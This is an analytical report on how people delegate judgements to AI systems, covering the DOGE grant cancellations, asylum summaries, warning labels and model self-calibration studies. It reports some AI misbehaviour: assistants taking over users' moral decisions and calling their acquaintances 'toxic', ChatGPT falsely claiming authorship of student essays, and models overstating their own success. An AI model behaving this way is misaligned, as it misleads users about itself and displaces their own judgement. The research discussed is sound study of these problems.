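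ChatGPT's answers may also have made little difference. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, so roughly 97% of them were cancelled. It had marked 1,057 as related to DEI and cancelled about 420 others without that label. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list of grants to keep, so a yes from ChatGPT was enough to end a grant. But DOGE also targeted grants simply for dating from the previous administration, so a no gave little protection.

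Fox's earlier lists suggest that he had partly made up his mind before he opened ChatGPT. He testified that he used it to "highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, which sounds more like looking for reasons than asking for a verdict. The case is therefore a better example of how a model can make a bulk decision look like the result of examining each grant than of someone innocently trusting a model too much.

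McMahon found the cancellations unlawful because they violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and because DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. All three grounds would have applied even if Fox had written every label himself instead of using AI. She ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices but did not require it to pay out the money immediately.

The ruling may not be final. Collins (2026) reported the day after it that it was not yet clear whether the government would appeal (*Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the case as ongoing in *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. One of the plaintiffs, the American Council of Learned Societies, has been pursuing a separate appeal over the closing of NEH offices and programmes, not the cancelled grants.

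### Faults in the question and faults in the answers

Some of ChatGPT's labels were absurd, and others were reasonable answers to a bad question. The table's last column is an assessment of what was mainly at fault in each example.

| Grant | ChatGPT's explanation for its yes | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War | The event affected Black civil rights | The question |
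| Digitising African-American newspapers from California | It preserves underrepresented voices | The question |
| A whaling museum's pavilion for a whale skeleton | It aims to create an "inclusive" experience | Both |
| Repairing a Dutch colonial house in Albany | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture | The answer |
| Digitising recordings of Boston Pops concerts | It shares valuable cultural heritage | The answer |
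| A history of plastics in American cities | The industry influenced city officials | The answer |

The words "at all" meant that any connection counted, so a careful human assistant would probably have listed the newspapers too. Fox agreed that the Colfax film counted as DEI because it was about "a singular race". McDonald thought that neither the film nor the newspapers did. The two men understood the term differently, and Fox did not specify in his question which meaning applied.

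DEI can refer to a way of recruiting staff, a political outlook, or any subject that involves a minority. Leaving ChatGPT to choose among these meanings risked what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call ambiguity collapse, and it does not seem to have chosen consistently. It counted one grant as DEI because it concerned Jewish writers, another because it preserved old recordings, and a third because its reading group would "develop critical thinking". The required format made this worse because it did not let ChatGPT answer that a project touched on DEI only in passing, or that the answer depended on the definition.

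Fox also told ChatGPT to respond "factually", and testified that he wanted it to "pull out anything related to DEI". Both phrases suit a tool that extracts information from a document. But whether a project relates to DEI depends on interpretation, so telling a model to be factual could not supply the missing definition.

The plastics answer is wrong on any normal reading of "DEI", and the question's bad wording does not excuse it. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied them. That is plausible, but she had no experiment to support it. An experiment could give the same model the same descriptions with a definition of DEI, neutral wording and the option to answer "unclear". A changed label would probably be due to the original question, but if the model still labelled the plastics project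 DEI, the fault would lie with the model.

A better model would have removed the absurd labels without fixing the process. In the law that created the NEH, Congress directed the agency to support work reflecting the nation's diversity, including the culture of minority and tribal communities. A model that classified every grant correctly would have given DOGE a more accurate list of projects that Congress had told the agency to support. As McMahon observed, a label's accuracy did not affect the outcome, because DOGE marked a grant for termination as soon as the grant had a label.

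### Summaries and drafts that shape a decision

Fox asked ChatGPT for a verdict, so he was fairly clearly handing over a judgement. This is harder to see when the task looks clerical. The UK's Home Office uses two tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o in asylum cases. One summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview, and the other answers caseworkers' questions about official information on the claimant's country. A caseworker still decides whether to grant asylum.

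Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, criticises how the Home Office checks these tools. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, and it based its findings on ministers' answers and letters and on freedom of information responses. According to the group:

- In the Home Office's own pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete enough that it removed them from the trial.
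- Later spot checks found a higher error rate than the pilot had.
- Home Office specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026.
- The Home Office does not tell claimants that it has used AI to summarise their case.

If the error rate had stayed at 9%, 900 of every 10,000 summaries would be flawed. The specialists would check 30 of the 10,000 and could expect to find about three of the flawed ones. The other flawed summaries, about 897, would be caught only if caseworkers noticed the errors themselves. Some surely would, and a flawed summary need not lead to a wrong decision. Open Rights Group's findings do not show how often caseworkers go back to the transcript, or how often summaries written by people contain similar errors.

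Summarising an interview requires judging what matters. If a claimant gives two different dates for an arrest and explains an hour later that there were two arrests, a summary that keeps the dates but leaves out the explanation makes the claimant look unreliable. A caseworker who reads only the summary may think hard about the case and reach a sensible conclusion from it, but which facts the model included may already have settled the outcome.

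Drafting raises a similar problem. In November 2026 the publication Transformer reported on ordinances drafted with ChatGPT in Kingsland, Georgia. Turning a policy into legal language involves further decisions, though it can look like typing to a council that has already decided what it wants. An ordinance that bans vehicles from a park, for example, has to define "vehicle", and the definition determines whether someone on an electric bicycle gets a fine. Councillors who vote for the text become responsible for that definition whether or not they noticed it.

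A person can review a draft by reading it carefully, but reviewing a summary also requires checking it against the original. A councillor who reads a draft ordinance closely can spot a bad definition and ask what the draft fails to cover, but a caseworker who reads a summary just as closely has no way of knowing about a second arrest that the summary left out.

### The English duty to inquire

In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that English law's existing rule about officials who act on too little information should cover officials who rely on AI. Since February 2026, people in the UK have had specific rights when a public body uses their personal data to make a significant decision about them by automated means alone. They can get information about the decision, respond to it, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. These rights do not apply if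 a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, even when an AI recommendation strongly influenced it. An official's signature can therefore leave the person affected with fewer guaranteed safeguards, so it matters whether the official's involvement was real.

The older rule comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester, in the 1970s. A newly elected council dropped its predecessor's plan to abolish selective grammar schools, so it had to select pupils within a few months. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary concluded that the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

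In the House of Lords, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the correct question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The correct question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

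Huq would extend the official's duty to inquire into the facts of a case so that it also covers the tool. An official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should find out whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is. The amount of inquiry required would depend on the legal power the official is using and how heavily they rely on the system. Unlike EU law, which is concerned with the purpose a maker declares for its system, this duty concerns what the official knew before trusting it.

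Lord Diplock's two tests describe well what went wrong with the humanities grants, although English law did not apply to them. Fox asked whether a project related to DEI, but the law allowed a grant to be ended for reasons such as a recipient breaking its terms. He also had access to the applications and did not open them.

The duty is limited because, as Huq explains, public bodies largely decide for themselves how much to investigate. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, even if further checks would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig wants a more demanding test where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because information about a system's reliability becomes central once an authority relies on that system.

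No court has to accept Huq's extension, and it would help only people who know they have something to challenge. If Open Rights Group is right that claimants do not learn about the summaries, few of them could complain that the Home Office did not look into the tool enough. Still, the Home Office would struggle to argue that it had no reason to look further, because its pilot found that 9% of summaries were unusable.

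### Delegated value judgements in private life

When people ask an assistant whether to forgive a friend, no law requires them to investigate it first, they sign nothing, and usually nobody else knows that a model was involved. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often people hand over such judgements. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, were working at Anthropic.

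Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. They cannot see a user's values in a transcript, so they mainly measured the *potential* for each of these. For value judgements, the potential arises when users delegate moral questions, or their understanding of their own values, to the assistant. The researchers graded it on four levels:

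| Level | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The assistant offers several perspectives and helps users clarify their own values |
| Mild | Users occasionally ask for its opinion but keep the final say |
| Moderate | Users regularly treat it as the judge of right and wrong, for example by asking whether they are a good person |
| Severe | Users systematically hand over moral judgement, for example by saying they trust only its ethical guidance |

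Severe cases were rare. Those involving value judgements made up more than 0.01% of conversations but less than 0.076%, the rate Sharma and colleagues found for distorted beliefs about reality. That is between 150 and about 1,100 of the 1.5 million conversations. At the same rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have between 10,000 and 76,000 such cases daily.

The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. In some of the personal conversations, the assistant called people the user knew "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without asking what the user cared about.

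These rates depend on how other models classified the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest on a four-level scale. More than 95% of Opus's grades were within one level of a human's, but this test is lenient because it counts confusing moderate with severe as agreement. Severe cases are so rare that even a small number of errors can greatly change the measured rate. If the true rate were 1 in 2,000, and the process wrongly graded another 1 in 2,000 conversations as severe, the measured rate would be double the true one. The measured rate could also be too low, since the screening removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

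### Why potential harm is not measured harm

Suppose two people each ask an assistant whether to stop speaking to a brother who keeps borrowing money. It tells both that their brother is toxic and that they should break off contact. The first person had decided to do so weeks ago and wanted someone to agree. The second would have forgiven him, but defers to the assistant and later regrets it. Their transcripts could be identical, with the same potential for harm, although only the second person has acted against their own values.

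Sharma and colleagues use the example of a doctor to make the same point. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about their illness. Every consultation therefore has the potential to disempower the patient, but good doctors use their position in the patient's interest.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as users returning to say they regretted following advice. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048%. Some users had sent messages that the assistant wrote for them and later said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases for value judgements, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because someone who has adopted an assistant's values may never notice, and someone who does notice has little reason to go back and tell the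 assistant.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average, which complicates the idea that these conversations are bad for people. The higher approval held for value judgements as well as for beliefs and actions. If developers train models on such ratings, they may be rewarding assistants for taking over decisions.

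But people gave these ratings before they could know how the advice would turn out, and those who rate conversations may not be typical. Sharma and colleagues allow that the approval could reflect flattery or a lasting human wish to defer to someone. It could also mean that some of the advice was good. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to ask the same people again months later and compare them with people who had taken the problem to a friend, since a friend can also call someone's brother toxic.

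### What a meaningful review would require

A reviewer's expertise is no use without the authority to say no. McDonald knew the agency and put his doubts about particular grants in writing, but this made no difference because DOGE could ignore him.

The reviewer also needs to know what the verdict is supposed to mean and what it is based on. If Fox had written down a definition of DEI before he started, anyone could have compared the labels with it. To check a summary, the reviewer needs the original document and a reason to open it. For any system, the reviewer should know roughly how often it is wrong and in what kinds of cases, which is the information Huq thinks officials should look for.

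Spending half an hour on each of the 1,057 applications marked as DEI would have taken two people about six and a half weeks of full-time work. Fox and Cavanaugh carried out most of the cancellations three weeks after their first meeting with the agency. An organisation can estimate the reading time in advance, and if its staff don't have that time, it should not describe the result as individual review.

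A reviewer can agree with most recommendations and still be checking them. Chairs of the National Endowment for the Humanities accepted more than nine in ten of their council's recommendations, with good reason, since experts had already read the applications. The rate of disagreement is informative when compared with the error rate. If a tool gets 9% of cases wrong and its reviewers overturn 1% of its verdicts, they are catching at most one error in nine. An organisation that does not know the error rate can add 50 cases with verdicts it knows are wrong. If reviewers overturn only ten of those, they are missing 80% of the planted errors.

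Thorough review can use up all the time the model saved, so most organisations will want to check some cases more closely than others. The person affected can often help with little extra work. An asylum claimant, for example, was at the interview and knows whether there were two arrests. If claimants could see the summary in a language they read before the caseworker decides, they could catch an omission that a specialist checking three summaries in a thousand would almost certainly miss.

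## Whether warnings and interfaces can correct users' beliefs

The screen where people use a model is the most convenient place to tell them when it is likely to be wrong. Many designers hope that a warning, a confidence rating or a short lesson will change which tasks people hand over. Sceptics expect people to learn to say that AI makes mistakes but to keep handing over the same tasks.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, point out that studies often fail to distinguish *scepticism* (recognising that an answer may be wrong), *verification* (checking it against another source) and *reliance* (letting it affect a decision). Schwartz doubted *Varghese* enough to look it up, failed to find it, and relied on it anyway.

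The review gives the sceptics some support. In a 2025 experiment by Spearing and colleagues, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims it had generated. The sceptics can't be right about every interface, though, because the "black box" presentation that Dreyfuss and Raux tested changed what people handed over.

### Why one label is not enough

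*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) gives designers 18 rules. The first two are to make clear what a system can do and how well it can do it. When 49 design practitioners looked for examples of the rules in 20 popular products, they found an activity tracker that followed the first by listing everything it measured, and a music service that followed the second by introducing its suggestions with "we think you'll like". Most products told users what the product could do, but the practitioners found more violations than applications of the second rule.

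Each of these features did one main job, but a chat assistant has thousands of uses and no single accuracy to report. In a hypothetical example, a user expects 80% accuracy on everything from an assistant that is right 95% of the time on grammar and 65% on citations. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the user should hand over only tasks with at least a 75% chance of success. Expecting 80% on everything, the user would mistakenly hand over citations too.

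| What the assistant tells the user | Accuracy the user then expects | What the user hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% on both tasks | Both |
| "I can make mistakes" | 70% on both tasks | Neither |
| Its accuracy on each task | 95% on grammar, 65% on citations | Grammar only |

The general warning stops the misuse but replaces it with disuse.

Even a correct accuracy figure for a single task can mislead if it describes the model working alone. Blanchard and colleagues cite a trial in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary resources. A label that correctly gave the models' accuracy as about 95% would have greatly overstated how well people did with them.

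Labels also go out of date. Amershi and colleagues tell designers to notify users when a system's capabilities change. If an assistant's maker replaces the model every few months, the label would need new figures each time.

### Measuring the gap in confidence

An assistant could instead show how likely each answer is to be right, if the model has some indication of this. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with users' confidence in the same answers. The study tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini on trivia.

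For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option relative to the other options. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Users read the question and the model's explanation of its answer, without seeing these probabilities, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

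The *expected calibration error* measures how far such estimates are from the truth. It sorts answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) · |*c*ₘ − *a*ₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m*, *N* is the total number of answers, *c*ₘ is the group's average confidence and *a*ₘ is the share of its answers that are right. Suppose someone rates 100 answers. They are 90% confident in 60 of them, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 50% confident in the other 40, of which 24 (60%) are right. Overconfidence and underconfidence both add to the error, which is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

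This measure doesn't show whether users can tell right answers from wrong ones. The user who expects 80% accuracy on both grammar and citations gets an error of zero on an equal mix of the two, because all the answers fall into one group and 80% of them are right. So Steyvers and colleagues also measured *discrimination*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

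| Calibration error | Model's own confidence | Users, ordinary explanations | Users, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

With ordinary explanations, users were much worse calibrated than GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, mostly because they were too confident. The calibration gap almost disappeared for GPT-4o mini, although that experiment also used a different kind of question. All three models were much better than users at discrimination, which means telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The models scored about 0.75 to 0.78 and users about 0.6, so the models' probabilities contained useful information that their explanations did not convey.

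Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions, since the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini got 63% of these right, compared with 85% of a broader sample of trivia, so someone with an accurate idea of its usual performance would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions wouldn't explain why users were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

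Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them discriminate between correct and incorrect answers. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. Across the three models, discrimination was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers that gave no reasons, only a phrase such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

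The last column of the table comes from a simulation. Another 179 people read explanations worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the model's real confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording matched that confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, "not sure" counted as a match if the model's confidence was 65% or lower, and "sure" if it was above 75%.

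Matched wording reduced the calibration error for every model and raised users' discrimination to between 0.65 and 0.69, so it did more than lower trust in every answer equally. But the researchers picked the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it is. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the error for GPT-3.5 was 0.203, still lower than 0.264 but a smaller improvement.

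People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could better tell when to doubt the model, but had only their own knowledge to use instead. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone at work who learns that an answer is doubtful can look it up or ask a colleague, so matched wording may help more there than it did in the experiment.

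These models date from 2024 or earlier. A later paper, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), summarises earlier studies as finding that only some signals of uncertainty help. In the paper's own experiment, as Blanchard and colleagues report it, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when these came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

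The finding about sources goes against Quattrociocchi and colleagues' worry that citations make answers more persuasive without making users more careful. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make answers easier to check, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete. Easier checking would help only if users open the sources.

### Disclaimers and what they change

The simplest remedy is a sentence saying that AI can be wrong. Models have mostly stopped including one in medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 language models 500 medical questions, three times each. The share of answers stating that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models.

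The decline looks real, but the starting figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and they queried the models through APIs, so they would have missed any notice that an app displays around the answer. They report a similar fall for medical images, but their 2025 average of 1.05% does not match their figures for individual models, which average about 10%.

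Disclaimers have not been a good guide to risk. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the question, but they did not test whether disclaimers affect what patients do.

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested the effect of a warning on 186 medical students. Each student chose between two plausible diagnoses in three ambiguous cases, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

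The paper's title overstates this result. As Kıyak and colleagues acknowledge, the students rarely took ChatGPT's advice, so the warning had little overreliance to correct. The margin of error is also wide enough that the warning could have roughly halved the rate of changes or doubled it. The trial is good evidence that a warning does little for people who are already wary of ChatGPT, but weak evidence about people who trust it.

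A disclaimer may not protect the organisation that displays it, either. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### Making people stop and think

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a disclaimer with two more elaborate remedies. They gave 400 people two difficult questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count. People answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice came in one of four forms:

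- plain advice with an explanation
- the same advice with a reminder to verify it
- advice with the words GPT-4o was least certain of highlighted in red or pink
- an argument that implied the answer without stating it, so that people had to work it out

The table shows how often people switched to GPT-4o's answer on the law school questions when it differed from their own.

| Form of advice | Switched when the advice was right | Switched when the advice was wrong |
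|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

On these questions, only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad. But each person answered only two of these questions, and the disclaimer did not improve that balance on the jars. With so many comparisons, the one significant improvement could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues add that people may learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer.

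Highlighting and implied answers mainly made people follow less advice, whether it was right or wrong. For both, the drop was statistically significant only for wrong advice. In the jar task, though, the implied answer clearly caused disuse too. Counting any move towards the advice as following it, people followed helpful advice 67% of the time instead of 91%, and unhelpful advice 57% instead of 85%. They also took much longer, and some probably thought working out the answer wasn't worth the trouble.

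The highlighting may have failed because it marked uncertainty about words rather than about the answer. A model can assign similar probabilities to "therefore" and "so" while giving a high probability to option B. The researchers had also manipulated GPT-4o's recommendations to produce enough wrong advice, so the highlighted words may have been a poor guide to whether the advice was right.

Whether a general loss of trust does more good than harm depends on how accurate the system is. Half of the advice on the law school questions was wrong. If instead 90 out of 100 suggestions people disagreed with were right, and highlighting changed their behaviour as much as it did in the table, they would reject about 13 more right suggestions and only about 2 more wrong ones. So as models improve, making people warier of all of a system's advice is more likely to leave them worse off.

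Some users are already too wary of AI for a warning about its mistakes to help. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT for a quiz. In 46 of them, students ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly, which was more common than following an incorrect one.

### Cues for particular tasks

Most of these remedies appear after the user has handed over the question. A cue about the type of task could appear while the user is still deciding whether to hand it over. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes deriving such cues from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers.

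Gu grouped the prompts into 30 types by similarity of meaning. Under the proposal, an assistant would show users the type it had assigned to their request and let them correct it. It would then pass the request to the model that had won the largest share of its comparisons on prompts of that type. For types with many ties, it would take precautions such as asking a clarifying question or having a second model check the work.

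Gu tested only whether knowing a prompt's type improves predictions of which model people would prefer and how difficult the prompt was, and found that it does. No users saw the cues, so nobody knows whether they would reduce misuse, and Gu warns that high scores could make people rely on a model too much.

There is good reason to take that warning seriously. If two models both invent citations but one writes better, the better writer might win 70% of comparisons and still be unfit for the task. A tie can mean that both answers were excellent or that both were useless. The win rate also compares models with each other, but someone deciding whether to delegate needs to know how the model compares with them. Thirty types may also be too few, given how much results varied within a single dataset in the study by Ren and colleagues.

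Plain descriptions of known weaknesses have better support. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues in which telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. Of these remedies, this one comes closest to reducing misuse without causing disuse, because it tells people when to doubt the system. Blanchard and colleagues call the approach promising but say the evidence is limited. None of the studies they reviewed compared riskier and safer kinds of content within one experiment.

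A short notice that appears when someone asks for legal citations would probably do more to correct their beliefs about the system than a permanent one at the bottom of the screen.

### Training before use

Training can cover more than a notice, but its effect depends on what it teaches. In the consultants' experiment, an introduction to prompting seems to have made people less accurate on the task that GPT-4 did badly. In Rismani and colleagues' study, learning how an assistant worked did not reduce the errors in cover letters. Neither lesson gave people much practice in questioning an answer.

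*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop for middle-school students changed how they used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. It argues that lessons should teach practical habits as well as how AI works, because students who can evaluate an explanation elsewhere may not think to do so when a model's answer sounds confident. It also recommends that researchers measure what students do as well as what they report. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the habits last or whether students also became more reluctant to accept good answers.

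Even long training leaves people vulnerable to AI errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive suggestions that were either error-free or contained serious planted errors, and the second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Since every physician had taken the course, the trial cannot show how much worse they would have done without it.

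### Letting users see when the model was wrong

People seem to learn most from finding out whether the answers were correct. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor. In the first four discussions, an AI assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth discussion tested how much people relied on it by then.

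When people saw the correct answer after each discussion, they trusted the consistently right assistant 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%. Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive. People evidently could not tell how accurate the assistant was just by talking to it at length.

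The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for its assigned answer, so it may have defended false claims more persistently than an ordinary assistant would. Still, the experiments suggest a remedy that few products offer. An assistant for lawyers could begin with a few practice questions, some of which it gets wrong, and show the correct answer after each. In the experiments, this kind of feedback reduced misuse without a general loss of trust, since people still trusted the reliable assistant.

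The practice questions would have to cover the tasks the assistant does badly. Otherwise, a lawyer who watched the assistant summarise ten statutes correctly might trust its citations more.

Feedback and the calibration error both require a correct answer, so neither can help a manager choose the most "qualified" applicant. An interface could ask the manager to set the criteria first, but none of these experiments tested such an interface.

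## Whether models can be trained to know and state their limits

The remedies so far rely on a designer, a teacher or an answer key to show users where a system fails. It would be simpler for the assistant to tell them. For example, it could warn a user who asks for legal citations that it often gets them wrong, and tell a user who asks which applicant to hire that the choice depends on what the employer wants.

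People disagree about whether developers can train models to know and state their limits. Optimists cite Steyvers and colleagues, who found that a model's probabilities already contain information about which of its answers are right. Sceptics such as Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard a model's "I'm not sure" as just more text. A lot depends on how well a model's statements about its abilities match what it can do.

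### Asking a chatbot about itself

Some users already treat a chatbot as an authority on itself. In 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce suspected that students in his animal science course had used ChatGPT. Inside Higher Ed reported that he copied their assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether the chatbot had written them. According to NBC News' *College instructor put on blast for accusing students of using ChatGPT* (2023), he tested each paper twice, and ChatGPT answered that it had written every one. He told the class that everyone would get a temporary "incomplete" and that those he found guilty would get zero.

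Texas A&M University-Commerce later said that nobody had failed the class or missed graduation because of the issue. The instructor had cleared several students, and several others had chosen to do a new assignment. One student admitted using ChatGPT in the course, so ChatGPT may have been right about some of the papers. But an instructor cannot identify who cheated by using a test that gives the same result for every paper.

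ChatGPT had no record to consult, because any conversation with a student would have taken place in another session, and using a model does not change its weights. It answered without looking anything up, just as it did when it told Schwartz that *Varghese* was real. Slashdot's *Professor Failed More Than Half His Class* reposted press coverage of another test, in which ChatGPT claimed a text as its own but added, correctly, that if someone had used it to help draft an email, it "wouldn't have a record of it", which undermined the claim.

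ChatGPT did not need to inspect itself either. A language model can compute how probable each word of an essay is, and some detection tools use these probabilities. But ChatGPT's answer did not have to depend on that calculation, and many people write predictable prose without AI.

An assistant has better evidence for some answers about itself than for others. If its standing instructions list a web search tool, for example, it can report that it has one. Predicting whether it will do a particular task well is harder, because this depends on abilities that nobody has listed.

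### Predicting success before trying a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how well models predict their own success on 1,140 short Python programming tasks. They asked each model for the probability that it would succeed at a task, then separately had it attempt the task. The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families.

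Every model overestimated its success rate. Most did better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the tasks they could do than to those they couldn't. More capable models were not generally better at this, although newer Claude models were better at it than older ones and less overconfident.

In a second experiment, each model received nine work contracts, one at a time, and could accept or decline each. It earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. The model could do about half of the tasks, so it would break even on average if it accepted everything. It kept a record of its earlier contracts and their results.

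All the models stayed overconfident, but some learned to be more selective. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon accepted only about half of the contracts and made money, while GPT-4.1 barely changed and made almost nothing. Sonnet profited because it started to decline the contracts it had given lower chances of success, though it had not become better at telling which ones it would succeed at.

An invented example shows why this works. A model receives 100 contracts and can do 50 of them. It gives half of the contracts a 90% chance of success, and can do 35 of these. It gives the other half a 70% chance, and can do 15. It accepts any contract with an estimated chance above 50%, so it accepts all 100.

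| Estimates | 50 contracts rated higher | 50 contracts rated lower | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 90%, accepts | 70%, accepts | $0 |
| 30 points lower | 60%, accepts | 40%, declines | $20 |

The estimates are in the same order in both rows, so discrimination is the same. This is encouraging for users, because they or a product's designers could correct for an assistant that was always overconfident by the same amount, but not for one whose estimates were unrelated to its success.

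Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions to accept or decline contracts were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, which suggests that the models act on the probabilities they state.

### Predictions during longer tasks

People often hand agents tasks with many steps, and an agent could stop partway and report that the work is going badly. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 software problems. Ten models had up to 70 tool calls for each problem, and after every call they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding.

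The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem, but for most models they did not. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on problems they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

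Several Sonnet models were much better at telling their correct answers from their incorrect ones when asked to reflect on an answer they had already submitted. A user may therefore get a more useful estimate by asking an agent to review its finished work than by asking about its progress halfway through. That estimate still comes too late to help with the original decision to delegate.

The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. Barkan and colleagues switched off reasoning in the first two experiments so that a model couldn't solve the task in its hidden reasoning before predicting whether it could. That makes the test cleaner but less like ordinary use. The experiments also didn't compare the models with people, who are often overconfident about their own work.

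### Confidence on easy and hard questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 how confident they were in their answers to six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. They tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles and underconfident on school science questions.

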